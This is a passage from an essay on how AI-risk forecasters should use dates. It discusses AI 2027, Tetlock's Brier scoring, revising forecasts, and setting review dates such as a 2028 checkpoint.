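Without a date, people may also be unsure what to do now. A minister who believes superintelligence would be fatal but may be fifty years away could reasonably deal with other problems first. And people who want a date may infer one anyway, as Yudkowsky found.

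### What a date is good for

The case for dates starts with urgency. A commenter on Val's post argued that the early arrival of superintelligence deserves extra attention, even if it is less likely, because people would have to act now. If superintelligence is twenty years away, governments will have other chances to respond. Someone replied that frightening early forecasts already spread more easily than late ones. On this view, readers should correct for that advantage before deciding how much extra attention early dates deserve. The first commenter agreed that longer timelines should get more coverage, and was keen to help people write something like *AI 2027* for a later date. A set of scenarios with different dates would make it harder for a newspaper to treat any one date as the deadline.

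Dates are also necessary for planning. Suppose a company needs two years to protect its models from foreign spies. If dangerous AI is ten years away, the company can wait for cheaper methods, but if it is three years away, the company should start within a year. A warning that dangerous AI will arrive eventually doesn't help the company decide when to start.

The remaining benefit of a deadline is accountability. In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complains that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague" and says it tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible. It also planned to award thousands in prizes for the best alternative scenarios, which gave critics a reason to commit to specifics too.

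Philip Tetlock has long made a similar complaint about experts. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner recall a 1951 American intelligence report that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, an intelligence analyst, later asked the people who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, so some of them could have claimed to be right whatever happened. Tetlock argues that nobody can score a forecast without a probability, a deadline and a clear definition of the event, so nobody can learn from it whom to trust.

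One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. If no catastrophe happens in 2027, a forecaster who gave it a 90% chance of happening that year scores 0.81, and one who gave it 10% scores 0.01. A forecaster who said that AI "could" kill us gets no score. A claim that something will happen eventually can be confirmed but never marked as a failure, because it has no deadline.

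Tetlock's objection is strongest against undated claims and ranges like MIRI's. Forecasters can answer it for the other forms of warning by adding numbers. For example, someone who proposes a tripwire could say that if a company crosses it without safeguards, there is a 30% chance of a serious accident within a year. That forecast can be scored only if a company does so.

Scoring is less useful for extinction forecasts, however. If extinction doesn't happen within the year, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance scores 0.01 and one who gave it 1% scores 0.0001, so their scores barely differ even though their forecasts differ tenfold. Tetlock's method needs many questions that are resolved soon, which a forecast of human extinction can't provide by itself.

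### Before and after the date passes

Forecasters can make a missed date less damaging in several ways, but most of the advice rests on judgement. The main exception is stating probabilities, which researchers have tested in experiments, though with forecasts of frost rather than AI.

The usual advice is to publish short-range predictions as well as the big one, much as Rode and Fischbeck recommend starting with small predictions. Kokotajlo did this in 2021, before *AI 2027*, when he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year account of what he expected from AI. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander credits him with getting nearly everything correct up to early 2025. The errors Alexander lists went in different directions. American limits on chip exports to China and an AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy both came earlier than Kokotajlo expected, while a surge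 in AI propaganda never happened. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the post.

This is one case, and Alexander picked it because it had turned out well. We also don't know how many people trusted *AI 2027* more because of it. Still, the reasoning is sound, since a reader who can check twenty small claims learns more about a forecaster than one who has to wait for a single large one. The most useful claims are ones that critics expect to fail.

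The recommendation to revise forecasts in both directions is also a judgement, based on the fact that good evidence won't always point the same way. Kokotajlo and colleagues opened their April 2026 update with "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" and said they tentatively planned to revise every quarter. A fixed schedule makes it harder to accuse forecasters of moving a date just before it expires. The disadvantage is that reporters could write every quarter that the predicted date of doomsday has moved.

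Publishing the reasons for each change helps readers find the mistake later. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, and explained that this was largely because it gave a lower estimate of AI's early effect on research. When METR's report surprised the group eleven months later, critics could see that this estimate was one of the first things to check.

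Forecasters should also say what was wrong, as the Parkfield seismologists' reviewers did. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their method based on METR's time horizons had "huge weaknesses", one being that nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need. In November they discussed why their model had failed to anticipate the acceleration, and admitted they had reached no strong conclusions. It is uncertain whether such admissions protect trust, since the salting experiment tested only explanations of a general policy.

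One can also set a review date in advance. Val proposed that if the situation in 2028 felt much as it did in mid-2025, people worried about AI should pause and reconsider their focus on doom. Val compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share automatically if it falls to a set price. Investors place such orders early because they may later find reasons to hold on. Val suspected that some of the fear came from emotional distress rather than evidence, so the danger would always seem imminent. This is speculation, but the case for a review date doesn't depend on it.

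Several commenters thought 2028 was the wrong year. One said that most people they knew with fairly short timelines considered 2032–2037 most likely, so a quiet 2028 would match about 80% of the predictions on record. Another suggested 2032 or 2034, because they expected growth in computing power to slow by about 2030. Kokotajlo replied that when he wrote *AI 2027* he thought the timeline was that short, and at that point he gave it a 50% chance by the end of 2028. A review in January 2028 therefore suits him better than it suits most of the people Val was addressing.

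A commenter also pointed out that little change by 2028 would be evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, but hardly any evidence about how dangerous it will be. Another weakness of Val's test is that AI has already changed so much since mid-2025 that 2028 is unlikely to feel the same, even if nobody comes to harm. Val had also expected people to find the situation ever more dire, and asked how anyone would tell real danger from habitual fear, but didn't answer that question in the proposal.

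A more useful review rule would specify what observation triggers a review and how the forecaster will respond. The AI Futures Project could promise, for instance, that if no superhuman AI researcher exists on 1 January 2028 and nobody has substantially slowed AI development, it will publish within a month which assumption failed and how its forecast for 2030 has changed. Forecasters with later medians could choose later dates. One commenter described doing something like this informally. They had expected superintelligence between 2035 and 2045, moved away from that forecast by about 2018 because nothing like ChatGPT existed yet, and returned to it when such systems appeared.

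Mowshowitz's advice to plan for both a 2027 arrival and a later one is judgement too, but it follows from not knowing the date. A government could order emergency checks on the most advanced models in early 2027 and also start a five-year programme to train inspectors. With only the training programme, the inspectors would be too late for a superintelligence in 2027, and with only the emergency checks, the government might have nobody qualified to do the work in 2032. Individuals face the same choice. Val had heard people say there was no point in saving for retirement because they wouldn't live that long. Anyone who stops saving will be poorer if the forecasters are wrong, while someone who keeps saving gives up only a little spending money if the forecasters are right.
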